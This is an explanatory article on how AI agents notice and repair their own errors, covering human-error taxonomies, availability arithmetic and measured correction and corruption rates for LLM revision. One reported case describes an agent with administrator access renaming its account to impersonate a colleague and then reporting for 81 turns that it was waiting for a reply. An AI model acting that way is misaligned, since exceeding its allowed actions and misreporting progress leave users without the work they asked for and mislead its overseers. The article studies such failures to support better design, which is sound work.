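# Self-correction by AI agents and the design of recovery from their errors

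## Operators, errors and recovery: the ideas needed

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools and reading the results. Agents write and run code, administer servers, handle orders and send messages. This makes them operators, as control-room engineers are, because an operator is any person or program whose actions change a system. Human operators often make errors, but most of these errors do no harm because the person notices in time or the machine lets them undo the action. Self-correction is an operator's ability to find and repair its own errors. Recovery design is what engineers build around the operator to keep the errors it misses small and reversible. Most of the vocabulary for both comes from two older fields, the psychology of human error and dependable computing, the branch of engineering that studies how systems fail and how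 to keep them working.

### The agent and its harness

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls, tracks state, and schedules checks and recovery.

The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness assembles a text containing the task, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads this text and writes a continuation. If the continuation contains a tool call, such as a command to copy a file with the name and destination filled in, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the record and returns the longer text to the model. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the run reaches a limit of steps, time or money. The model receives only the results of its calls,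 so it cannot detect an error that leaves no trace in them unless it makes another call to check.

Wang and colleagues write a run as a sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂ and so on, where x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, a is an action and o is the result the agent observes. A task consists of a condition G that the final state must meet, a set I of conditions that must hold along the way, a set A of permitted actions and a budget B. The agent completes the task if G is true at the end. It completes the task within policy only if every action also belonged to A and the conditions in I held wherever they applied. Stopping early and handing over to a person can count as a safe ending even though G is false.

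Besides the conversation, the state x includes files, accounts, payments and sent messages, which stay as they are when the run ends. Wang and colleagues describe a released log in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Renaming the account and sending the message were the only two of its 98 actions in 22 minutes that changed anything outside the agent. Wiping the agent's memory and starting again would have left both changes in place.

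### Slips, lapses and mistakes; faults, errors and failures

The British psychologist James Reason and the American cognitive scientist Donald Norman developed the classification of human error that investigators of aviation, industrial and medical accidents now use. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend to perform. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors by whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip (a failure in carrying out the plan) or a lapse (a failure to remember part of it). If they did but still missed their aim, the plan was at fault and the error is a mistake.

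Reason's examples come from medicine. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who adjusts a kidney patient's antibiotic with the wrong formula has made a mistake, and so has a junior doctor who makes no adjustment because they don't know that kidney disease calls for one.

Agents also make slips, lapses and mistakes. An agent that means to empty a temporary folder but leaves one level out of the path has made a slip. One that switches off a safety check to run a test and never switches it back on has had a lapse. One that wrongly blames a slow server on a full disk, then deletes the logs with correct commands, has made a mistake. These names fit agents better than the explanations behind them do. Norman traced many slips to practised routines that run with little attention, which is why skilled people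 make more of them than beginners. There is no particular reason to think that a language model's wrong file path has the same origin.

The distinction matters because a remedy for slips may do nothing for mistakes. *The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 2013) gives the example of a box that asks whether the user really wants to close a window. Someone who hit the wrong keys is surprised by the box and cancels. Someone who meant to close a window, but has the wrong one active, expects the box and accepts without reading it. Mistakes are also generally harder to find. Every action under a wrong plan agrees with the plan, so checking the actions finds no error and may even add confidence. A wrong diagnosis also tends to be reasonable, and the first steps that follow from it often seem to help, so hours or days can pass before anyone discovers the mistake.

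Engineers give the word "error" another meaning. For Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard reference from 2004, an error is a condition of the system: the part of its state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the service that the system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. An error is latent as long as no message or signal has revealed it. (Confusingly, the same paper uses "mistake" for an unintended action, which is close to what Norman calls a slip.)

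In this scheme, an operator's wrong command is a fault, the wrong state it leaves behind is an error, and the failure comes later, when somebody relies on the part that is wrong. The failure may never come, because another command may overwrite the bad value first, nobody may need it, or a spare copy may stand in. A failure can also spread, since the failure of one component is a fault for every component that depends on it. In ordinary usage, the wrong step is the error and the wrong state is the damage. That is clear enough for most purposes, but the engineers' terms highlight the interval between the wrong command and the failure, when someone can still put things right.

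When an agent's state is wrong, the error is often a sentence. For example, an agent may wrongly note early in a run that it has contacted the right colleague, and everything afterwards builds on that note. Conventional integrity checks can confirm that a stored item is intact, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can still be wrong, because its correctness depends on what it means and where it came from.

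### Five stages between an error and a finished task

Recovery takes five steps: noticing that something is wrong, finding where it went wrong, diagnosing the cause, repairing the damage and finishing the task. An operator can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

A firm asks an agent to move 200 newly signed contracts from an intake folder to the folder for active clients, and then to send the account managers a list. The agent writes a short program that looks up each client's status in a spreadsheet and uses it to pick the destination. The spreadsheet is out of date and shows 30 returning clients as closed, so the program moves their contracts to the archive.

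The tool result, "200 files moved", is true, but an agent that takes it as proof of success will not notice the error. To notice it, the agent has to count the files in the active folder and find 170.

The agent now has evidence that 30 contracts are missing, but not of where they went. The intake folder is empty. If the agent decides that the upload must have been incomplete and writes to 30 clients for fresh copies, it has noticed the error but failed to locate it. A search by file name would have found the contracts in the archive and suggested that the error lay in where the program was set to move them.

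An agent that does search may locate the error but fail to diagnose it. It may attribute the wrong destination to a typo in its program, move the 30 files by hand and carry on. That repairs the visible damage, but the spreadsheet still shows the clients as closed, so next week's contracts will also go to the wrong place.

With a better diagnosis, the agent traces the error to the spreadsheet and corrects the entries. Moving the 30 files back does not fully repair the damage, because four of them had the same names as old contracts in the archive and overwrote them in the original move. The active folder now holds the correct number of files, 200, but the four old contracts are still missing from the archive, a folder that nobody had asked the agent to touch.

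If the firm keeps backups, the agent can restore the four old contracts. It still has to send the list to the account managers. An agent that has spent its last thirty steps in the archive may finish by reporting its repairs accurately and never send the list.

Real runs show some of the same gaps. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those, no agent acted on it. Something flagged a deviation in 31 per cent of all the runs, but the response never removed the wrong state, so a noticed error should not be counted as a repaired one. Because the researchers chose runs that had failed, the figures do not measure how often agents recover. Also, only one model instance judged each run.

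The agent need not perform all five steps itself. The harness can count files after every move, a person can work out why the count is wrong, and a backup can supply what the agent destroyed. In 1981, Norman made the related point that people can catch a slip already under way only if they have a monitoring mechanism separate from the one that selects and carries out the act. An agent's builder can decide what that monitor is and where to put it.

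### Designing on the assumption that errors will happen

In 1988 the Soviet Union lost its spacecraft Phobos 1 on the way to Mars after a ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands. The omission started a test sequence meant for use on the ground, and the craft began to tumble. The magazine *Science* attributed the loss to bad luck. In a commentary for the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, Norman replied that the design was at fault. He argued that if radio noise had corrupted the command, people would have asked why the system had no protection against noise, and that human error is at least as predictable as noise.

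*The Design of Everyday Things* turns this attitude into advice. Designers should study the causes of error and reduce them, have the system check whether a command makes sense before running it, let people undo actions, and make irreversible actions harder to take. They should also make errors easier to discover and correct, and treat a faulty command as an approximation to what the person wanted. Little of this depends on the operator being human. An undo function restores a folder whether a person or an agent moved the files, and a check on the size of a payment works just as well on an agent's request. The causes of error, however, have to be studied afresh for agents.

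Reason adds that how bad the outcome is depends far more on the circumstances than on the psychology of the slip. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is funny, but a wrong control movement at Chernobyl was a necessary part of a catastrophe. One of the fourteen basic premises of *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) is that tolerating, detecting and recovering from errors matter as much as preventing them. By then the idea was common enough among researchers to be listed as a premise.

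Computer engineers took up the same idea in recovery-oriented computing, a project that David Patterson of Berkeley and Armando Fox of Stanford led from 2001 to 2006. In *Embracing Failure*, Brown and Patterson (2001) argued that builders of Internet services wrongly assumed that they could make hardware and software failures negligible, that they could predict how a system would fail, and that maintenance was free of error. To counter the last assumption, they cited a study of the American telephone network in which human error caused 52 per cent of the outages not due to overload. They wanted systems that detect problems quickly, help people diagnose them, and survive further errors during a repair. They also wanted engineers to exercise the repair mechanisms regularly on the live system, because recovery code is hard to test and therefore often broken. They meant these measures to complement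 the older methods of avoiding failure.

The arithmetic behind the project is short. Availability is the share of time in which a system does its job:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

A system that runs for 100 hours on average before it fails and then needs 2 hours of repair has an availability of 100/102, or 98.04 per cent. Doubling the running time raises availability to 200/202, and halving the repair time raises it to 100/101. Both equal 99.01 per cent, because availability depends only on the ratio of the two times. Over 10,100 hours, either system is down for 100 hours, the first in fifty outages of two hours and the second in a hundred outages of one hour. *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) makes the same point about a tenfold increase in running time and a tenfold cut in repair time.

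*Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (Fox, 2002) gives reasons to prefer faster repair even when the gains are equal, which the formula does not capture. First, customers can check a claim about repair time. Disk makers quoted 120 years between failures, which few buyers could test, but repairs took hours or days and anyone could time them. Second, short outages do less harm. In April 2002 the auction site eBay was down for 280 minutes in one stretch, which made news and put customers' loyalty at risk. Fox reckoned that a six-minute outage every week would have meant the same availability and that hardly anyone would have noticed.

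Recovery that takes little time and loses little work also makes a detector useful even if it raises many false alarms, as Fox explains in *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, a later summary of the project, because the system can then restart on suspicion. Similarly, a checker of an agent's work that is often wrong is tolerable when each alarm causes a pause of a few seconds, but much less so when each alarm throws away an hour of progress.

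Two cautions apply when the formula is used for agents instead of servers. First, a misfiled contract is harder to notice than a crashed server, and the time to repair includes the time before anyone notices. If the firm in the example finds the gaps in its archive after a month, its repair time is at least a month, however fast the backup system works. Second, the formula assumes that repair is possible. Restarting a program does not restore an overwritten file that has no copy, so the only remedies are to make such errors rarer or to keep copies.

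## How people catch their own errors, and what an agent has in place of each way

Recovery cannot begin until somebody notices the error. To study how people do this in daily life, the psychologist Abigail Sellen had 75 people keep diaries of their errors and how each one was noticed. They recorded nearly 600 errors, from fumbled movements to bad judgements. In *Detection of Everyday Errors*, Sellen (1994) sorted the ways of noticing them into three broad groups: people noticed the action itself, noticed its outcome, or ran into something that stopped them. Errors that somebody else pointed out make a fourth group.

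### Four ways of noticing

A typist often knows without looking at the screen that they have hit the wrong key, because the movement felt, looked or sounded different from what they planned. Sellen calls this action-based detection. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) gives a slower example: someone who wants coffee makes tea. They follow a familiar routine while their attention is elsewhere, and notice the error when their attention returns to what they wanted. Other people usually could not catch this error, because they would see nothing wrong with making tea.

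In outcome-based detection, a person notices an error because its result surprises them. Someone who puts salt in their coffee, for example, finds out at the first sip. The person must have expected a different result, be able to perceive the actual one, pay attention to it, and connect the surprise with what they did. People also look for errors that they know they tend to make. In January, many check whether they have written last year's date.

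Sometimes people discover an error because it stops them from going further. A person who has picked the wrong key, for example, finds out when the door will not open. Sellen calls this detection by a limiting function. Sometimes another person has to point out the error, as when a passenger tells the driver that they have missed the turning.

The diarists' errors came to light through their outcomes far more often than in any other way. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) gives the shares from Sellen's 1990 account of the study: 39.5 per cent through the outcome, 15.6 per cent through another person, 11.2 per cent through the action and 7.6 per cent through a limiting function. The remaining 26.2 per cent were lapses, which Sellen counted separately because people discover them differently. A forgotten step leaves no action to notice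 and often has no visible result, so something has to remind the person. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives the example of coming home to find the letter you meant to post still on the hall table.

These shares cover only the errors that were discovered, since a diary cannot include an error its owner never learned of. The number of missed errors can be very large. Alexander describes a 1962 study in which an observer watched nine nurses give out medicines and counted 93 errors, none of which the nurses had noticed. Projected over a year, the count came to about 51,000 errors, compared with 36 reports filed.

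### What pilots caught and what controllers caught

Alexander's own study used reports that airline crews sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential American scheme for reporting incidents. From 1,091 reports on eleven types of airliner, Alexander kept the 245 that involved a crew error and explained how it was discovered. There were 101 lapses, 94 mistakes and 49 slips. The table shows the share of each type that different people noticed, where the report made clear who noticed the error.

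| Who noticed | Slips | Lapses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made the error | 14.0% | 25.9% | 18.9% |
| The other crew member | 25.6% | 16.5% | 22.2% |
| Air traffic control | 60.5% | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| Other ground staff | 0% | 5.8% | 3.3% |

Alexander concluded that pilots catch most of their slips before anything reportable happens, and that lapses and mistakes are more likely to need a controller. The evidence is indirect. Controllers caught more than half of the reported errors of every type, and the differences between types were not statistically significant, so the conclusion rests on how few slips appear in the reports at all. Crews often file a report to gain immunity for a violation that a controller has already seen, which inflates the share of errors caught by controllers.

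The reports are more informative about what happened inside the cockpit. In 120 cases, Alexander could tell what prompted the pilot or a colleague to notice the error. Routine checks, which pilots make at set points whether or not they suspect anything, were the most common prompt, at 30.8 per cent. Alarms accounted for 13.3 per cent, and limiting functions, such as a flight computer rejecting an entry, for 4.2 per cent. Routine checks were most useful for catching lapses, revealing 17 of the 36 for which Alexander lists a prompt. It makes sense that a scheduled check would help here, because a pilot who has forgotten to do something is not waiting for a result. The check may come late, however, and these errors had all lasted long enough to become incidents.

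### Why mistakes are hardest to catch

Reason links his error types to three levels of performance that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen had distinguished. Slips and lapses happen at the skill level, where people carry out practised routines. Mistakes happen at the rule level, where people apply a known solution to a familiar kind of problem, and at the knowledge level, where they have to work out a solution to a new problem.

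Alexander reports that Reason averaged several laboratory studies and found that people detected 86.1 per cent of their own skill-based errors. *Human Error Types* (2024), an entry in SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, gives average detection rates of 86 per cent for skill-based errors, 73 per cent for rule-based errors and 70 per cent for knowledge-based errors, though the ranges behind these averages overlap a good deal. It also reports that people both detect and correct roughly 70, 50 and 25 per cent of these errors, respectively. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the levels differ much more in correction than in detection, since people correct about four in five of the skill-based errors they notice but only a little over a third of the knowledge-based ones.

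The studies behind Reason's average were small, and the participants worked at their own pace. In one, by Allwood, 16 people thought aloud while solving two statistical problems. They caught 87 per cent of their errors in execution and 52 per cent of their errors in choosing a method. In another, by Rizzo and colleagues, 16 people searched a database and caught 1,097 of their 1,277 errors. They missed 16 per cent of slips and lapses and 18 per cent of knowledge-based mistakes on one set of tasks, but 5 per cent and 32 per cent on the other, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the task.

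Blavier and colleagues explain the difference in how people detect slips and mistakes by noting that people compare their actions with their intentions. A slip conflicts with the intention, so the person can notice it from the action alone. A mistake is consistent with the intention, so the person has to discover it from the outcome, a limiting function (a constraint that blocks further action) or another person.

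The outcome may not reveal the error either, if it is what the wrong plan predicted. A pilot who mishears an instruction and climbs to the altitude they heard will see nothing wrong on the instruments. Only the controller, who knows both the assigned altitude and the actual one, can see the difference. The agent that misfiled 30 contracts was in the same position, because its program sent every file where the spreadsheet indicated.

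In Alexander's reports, pilots caught 12 of their 24 knowledge-based errors themselves, but only 3 of 29 rule-based ones. Alexander suggests that people who know they are improvising keep checking whether it worked, while people who apply a familiar rule feel sure of it and don't check. The numbers are small, but if something similar holds for agents, jobs that look routine need scheduled checks at least as much as unusual ones.

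### Re-reading the command or the answer

People can often feel a wrong keystroke as they type it. An agent's nearest equivalent is to re-read a command it has written and compare it with its plan, provided that the plan is also in its input. If the harness runs each tool call as soon as the model finishes writing it, the agent can't re-read the command before it takes effect.

An agent has a far better record of its actions than a person does. People often fail to register routine actions. James Reason gives the example of standing in the shower and not knowing whether you have already shampooed your hair. An agent can look up every command and result word for word, as long as the harness hasn't cut them from the input or summarised them. But the record contains an intention only if the agent wrote it down, and it has no entry for a step the agent forgot. To find a lapse, the agent or the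 harness has to compare the record with a list of what should have happened.

Re-reading can help a language model catch its own error only if the model can judge its answer by a second signal, one that can differ from the signal that produced the answer. A model writes in small units of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it always picks the most probable token, confidence based on those same probabilities will favour the answer it gave, whether or not that answer is right.

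In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such a signal. They gave 7,227 trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection to Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model. Gemma answered each question and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and finally asked for a second answer. They repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, and with MNLI, a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

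On the trivia questions, Gemma rejected 32 per cent of its wrong answers and only 2 per cent of its right ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it gave a different one 97 per cent of the time, and roughly a third of the changed answers were right. Accuracy rose from 75.5 per cent on the first answer to 79.2 per cent on the second.

The researchers also recorded Gemma's internal activity at the line break directly after the answer, before the request to check it. They trained a simple classifier to predict from this activity whether Gemma would approve the answer. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen noticed error above a randomly chosen missed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the token probabilities scored 0.48, its stated confidence 0.74 and the internal activity 0.96. The internal activity therefore contained much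 information about the coming verdict that the stated confidence did not.

It was harder to predict which of the changed answers would be right. Gemma's stated confidence and other outward signals predicted this no better than chance, and its internal activity scored only 0.61. The corresponding scores were 0.77 for Qwen and 0.86 on the MNLI problems.

This correlation could be a by-product of something else, so Kumaran and colleagues also intervened in the model. When they erased the internal representation of the answer, Gemma lost almost all of its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone brought back about three quarters of that ability. Removing only the activity at the line break made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

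So a model that re-reads its answer has some information about whether it is wrong, at least for short factual answers. The models did not use tools or write out their reasoning, and a wrong step in a long task may not leave such a clear trace. Even on these short answers, asking Gemma whether it was sure would have missed two thirds of its errors. Kumaran and colleagues suggest monitoring the internal signal and triggering a second attempt only when it indicates that the model can do better. That requires access to the model's internals, which a firm has if it runs an open model on its own machines but usually lacks if it rents one over the internet.

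Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers the researchers had made up than its own, especially when the made-up answers were implausible. This is probably because a model's own wrong answers are the ones it found most plausible, which also makes people's own mistakes hard for them to see.

### Reading tool results

People receive a lot of information about outcomes without asking for it. One pilot in Alexander's reports meant to set a frequency on the spare radio channel but changed the active channel by accident, and noticed when the radio went quiet. An agent that made the same error through a software tool might receive only the message "frequency set", with no background noise whose absence could alert it.

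An agent's builder can use the conditions for noticing a surprising outcome as a checklist. The agent should have an expectation, so the harness can require it to state the expected result before a call, such as 200 files in the active folder. The effect should be perceptible, so the tool should return the number of files in each destination folder instead of the number moved. Somebody has to check the result, and the harness can run the query itself if the agent does not. The last condition, connecting the surprise with the action, is the hardest to build in, and agents often overlook evidence of their errors that is already in the record.

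If an agent is given the expected number of files, it can check a thousand folders in the time a clerk needs for one. But it is worse than a person at catching errors it has made before. People check the date in January because they remember getting it wrong in past years. An agent doesn't remember its earlier runs, so someone has to put the lesson into its input or turn it into an automatic check.

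Neither an expectation nor a tool result will reveal a step that the agent never took. Alexander traced 20 of the pilots' lapses, and none of their slips, to interruptions. A long detour to fix an unexpected problem can similarly interrupt a software agent and make it lose track of the original task. The pilots' routine checks suggest that the harness should compare the task list with the record at fixed points and again before it accepts the agent's final answer.

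### Refused commands

Permission errors and type checks stop an agent much as a door that will not open stops a person. A permission error occurs when the agent's account lacks the right to do something, and a type check rejects a value of the wrong kind, such as a word where a number belongs. One of the pilots had a similar experience when the flight computer would not accept a new restriction, and realised after another attempt that they were using the wrong mode.

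Limiting functions revealed few errors in either the diaries or the cockpit, but there is no reason to expect the same proportion for agents. A physical barrier costs money and gets in people's way, while a rule that refuses any payment above a set amount takes a few lines of code. However, software has only the barriers that somebody put there. For example, a file path that is wrong by one level is usually still valid. The agent that renamed its own account to "Alex Turner" was logged in as an administrator, and the system might well have refused the change from an ordinary account.

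A refusal helps correct an error only if the person or agent draws the right conclusion from it. A person whose key does not turn may realise they have the wrong key, or may push harder. An agent that receives only the word "failed" has little reason to suspect its plan and may look for another way to carry it out. A message that names the broken rule, such as "this account may not change display names", gives the agent a better chance of recognising the error.

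### A reviewer or a user

Other people are particularly useful for catching mistakes, because they may not share the wrong intention behind them. Blavier and colleagues cite experiments by Doireau and colleagues (1997) in which people watching someone else's work caught only about 30 per cent of the errors, but caught mistakes more easily than slips. Observers did better if they were experts and if they watched the work as it happened. Slips are hard for observers to catch because they can't see what the person intended. This is less of an obstacle with an agent that wrote down its plan, because a reviewer can compare the plan with the commands.

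An agent often works with nobody watching. An airline pilot has a colleague in the next seat and a controller on the radio, both following the flight as it happens. An agent's user may see only the closing message, which the agent wrote and which will repeat any mistake the agent has not noticed. The controller can catch a misheard altitude because they know the altitude they assigned and can see the aircraft's actual altitude on their screen. An independent reviewer of an agent's work similarly needs the original request and a direct view of the result.

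Putting the target where everyone can see it may also help. On highly automated aircraft, the crew member who had not made the error noticed it in 26 of 121 reports, compared with 7 of 124 on conventional aircraft. Alexander had predicted the opposite, reasoning that automation makes it harder to see what a colleague is doing. The difference may be because automated cockpits have additional displays of the target altitude, or because crew members there noticed errors later, so more of those errors ended up as reports.

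The table matches each human way of noticing with what an agent has, and with measures that a builder can take to strengthen it.

| How people notice | What an agent has | Design that strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| From the action itself | Its own written commands and answers | Have the agent write down its plan; add a pause between writing an important command and running it; monitor the model's internal signal where there is access |
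| From the outcome | The results of its tool calls | Have it state the expected result first; build tools that return the resulting state; query that state separately |
| By being stopped | Permission errors, type checks and other refusals | Grant narrow permissions; require strict formats; name the broken rule in the error message |
| By being told | A reviewer or a user | Supply the original request, the full record and a direct view of the result |
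| By being reminded of a forgotten step | A task list to compare with the record | Run the comparison at fixed points and before accepting the final answer |

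## Measuring whether a second look helps or harms

An agent that reviews its work may fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Gemma's accuracy on trivia questions rose by almost four percentage points on the second answer. That net change is the share of answers that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. Anyone deciding whether to add a revision step needs to know both shares, because the same model behaviour can raise accuracy on one batch of tasks and lower it on another.

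### Four counts and two rates

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) describes a way to measure how often revision fixes wrong outputs and how often it spoils right ones. An evaluator collects tasks with checkable results and scores each of the model's outputs as a success or a failure. The model then revises its outputs, and the evaluator scores them again by the same rule, such as a match with a known answer or a set of software tests. Each task then falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, corrected (wrong before, right after) or corrupted (right before, wrong after).

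The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong outputs that the revision makes right. The corruption rate, γ (gamma), is the share of initially right outputs that it makes wrong. Let p be the success rate before revision. The wrong outputs are a share 1 − p of the total, so corrections add (1 − p)c to the success rate, and corruptions take away pγ:

change in success = (1 − p)c − pγ

This is bookkeeping, so it holds exactly for any set of tasks on which all four counts are available.

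Reitich's main example uses 500 arithmetic problems and two openly available models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model first solved the problems alone, then again with the other model's worked solutions in its input. This differs from unaided self-correction because each model sees outside solutions, but the counting works for any step that may replace one output with another.

| | Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions | Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solutions |
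|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 305 | 163 |
| Corrupted | 114 | 10 |
| Corrected | 32 | 263 |
| Wrong before and after | 49 | 64 |
| Success before, p | 0.838 | 0.346 |
| Correction rate, c | 32/81 = 0.395 | 263/327 = 0.804 |
| Corruption rate, γ | 114/419 = 0.272 | 10/173 = 0.058 |
| Change, (1 − p)c − pγ | 0.064 − 0.228 = −0.164 | 0.526 − 0.020 = +0.506 |
| Success after | 0.674 | 0.852 |

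Llama corrected two in five of its errors, so a report that listed only the repairs would have made Mistral's help look worthwhile. But Llama started with 419 right answers and only 81 wrong ones, and it changed 114 of the right answers to wrong ones. Even if it had fixed all 81 errors, it would have ended with fewer right answers than it started with.

The total numbers of right answers before and after self-correction don't determine the four counts. For example, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after self-correction. It could have changed 8 right answers to wrong ones and corrected none, or changed 17 right answers to wrong ones and corrected all 9 of its original errors.

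### Why revision so easily harms a good operator

Revision helps when (1 − p)c is larger than pγ. Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the break-even condition:

c = γp/(1 − p)

Revision raises the success rate p only if the correction rate c exceeds γp/(1 − p), where γ is the corruption rate. The multiplier p/(1 − p) is the number of right outputs for every wrong one. At a success rate of 0.75 it is 3, so c must be more than three times γ. At 0.95 it is 19, and since c cannot exceed 1, even fixing every error would not make up for a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5 per cent.

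Suppose a revision step corrects 40 per cent of wrong outputs and corrupts 5 per cent of right ones. On 1,000 tasks with a success rate of 0.75 before revision, it fixes 100 outputs and breaks about 38. With a success rate of 0.95, it fixes 20 and breaks about 48. The revision step is equally accurate in both cases, but when the agent succeeds more often, there are fewer wrong outputs to fix and more right ones to break.

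Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested unaided self-correction in 29 open models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested. Llama 3.1 70B, one of those 20, started with 89 per cent of its answers right. It corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers, or 35 per cent, and changed only 5.4 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Because it had far more right answers to begin with, that 5.4 per cent came to 159 answers, and the model would have needed to correct 46 per cent of its errors to break even.

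In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, self-correction by five models worsened 342 answers and improved 233. Accuracy fell by 2.6 per cent on easy questions, 1.8 per cent on medium ones and 1.1 per cent on hard ones. In about 70 per cent of the cases where an answer got worse, the model had found fault with an answer that had nothing wrong with it.

A model with a high success rate can still gain from a second look, but only if its corruption rate is close to zero. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave models logical formulas and asked for values that make each formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 97 to 100 per cent because it fixed every wrong answer and corrupted none of the right ones.

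### What happens when the model keeps revising

If one round helps, it is tempting to run several. After each round, the successes are the right outputs that survived plus the wrong outputs that the model corrected:

new p = p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)c

The success rate stops changing when corrections and corruptions balance, that is, when (1 − p)c = pγ. Solving for p gives the level that repeated revision approaches:

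p* = c/(c + γ)

The value p* is also the break-even point, so an operator below it gains from revision and one above it loses. Each round multiplies the distance from p* by 1 − c − γ. With c = 0.40 and γ = 0.05, p* is 0.889 and the multiplier is 0.55. An agent that starts at 0.75 rises to 0.813 and then 0.847, while one that starts at 0.95 falls to 0.923 and then 0.907. Both converge to 0.889 regardless of where they started.

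Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They used the rates measured in a single round of revision to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predicted curve closely matched the results. They also set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0 to 100 per cent, and its accuracy converged on the same level each time. If γ is zero, the limit is 100 per cent as long as c is above zero. They simulated this case by stopping revision as soon as an answer was right. In practice, that requires a verifier that can recognise a right answer.

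The derivation assumes that c and γ stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant for Llama 3 8B, but in their procedure the model received only its latest answer, whereas an agent's input often contains all its earlier attempts. There is also reason to expect c to fall whatever the input contains, because the first rounds fix the easy errors and leave the harder ones.

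Some results do not fit constant rates. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), a study of correction in reasoning models, Qwen3-8B did best after the second of three rounds and declined slightly in the third. Constant rates can't produce a peak at round two, although a drop that small could be noise. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) gave coding agents feedback on long programming tasks over three attempts. The agents kept adding required features, but in the third attempt some broke existing functions. The pass rate on tests of existing functions fell from 95 to 90 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 85 to 80 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but rose from 95 to 100 with GPT-5.3-Codex. The formula is therefore best for judging whether a second or third round is worth testing, and the later rounds need their own counts.

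### Rates belong to a task, a prompt and a model together

Measuring c and γ once for each model and reusing the values does not work, as a test of program revision shows. Reitich had Llama 3.2 write programs for 960 short Python tasks and kept the 357 that passed their tests. Llama then revised each original program in two separate runs, once with only the task and the program in its input, and once with an additional helper file that Mistral had written. The model, core instruction, settings and tests were the same in both runs.

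Llama broke 28 of the 357 working programs without the helper file and 100 with it, so γ rose from 0.078 to 0.280. The helper file might also have improved the correction rate, but the test could not show this because every program worked to begin with. Adding context meant to be useful to a review step can change its rates, so builders need to measure them again.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers, ranging from a strong push to keep the answer to a strong push to change it. Average accuracy fell under all five, but it fell least under a neutral request to double-check. The more forceful requests to change answers added more new errors than corrections.

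The task can matter even more. The counts that Stav and colleagues published show that Claude Haiku 4.5 corrupted none of its right answers on the logical formulas, where it could check its answer against the question, but 38 per cent of them on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a difficult reasoning benchmark.

Even within one kind of task, a change in the mix of easy and hard cases can make a forecast inaccurate. When Reitich used pooled rates to predict Mistral's accuracy on new arithmetic problems with the same mix of difficulty, the average error was 0.8 percentage points. The error rose to 7.1 points when the new problems were all of one difficulty. Using separate rates for each difficulty reduced this error to 3.8 points.

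### What to log

For every revision in the trial, the log should contain:

- the task, its type and the version of the model
- the whole input to the revision, including the instruction and any helper's output
- the output before and after, and which of the two the harness delivered
- success or failure before and after, by the same rule, with a flag for outputs the scorer could not read
- the time and tokens that the revision used

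Results can look stable partly because the harness kept the old answer by default, which is easy to overlook. In one of Zhang's runs, the model OLMo 3 7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision, with no corrections or corruptions, but the harness had defaulted to the old answer in 432 of the 1,319 cases.

The score must also come from something other than the reviser's own judgement. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) reports an "overshoot rate" of 8.2 per cent for its correction system, the share of tasks on which a revision raised the error score by more than a set margin. The system's own detector produces that score, so the rate leaves out any corruption that the detector scored as an improvement.

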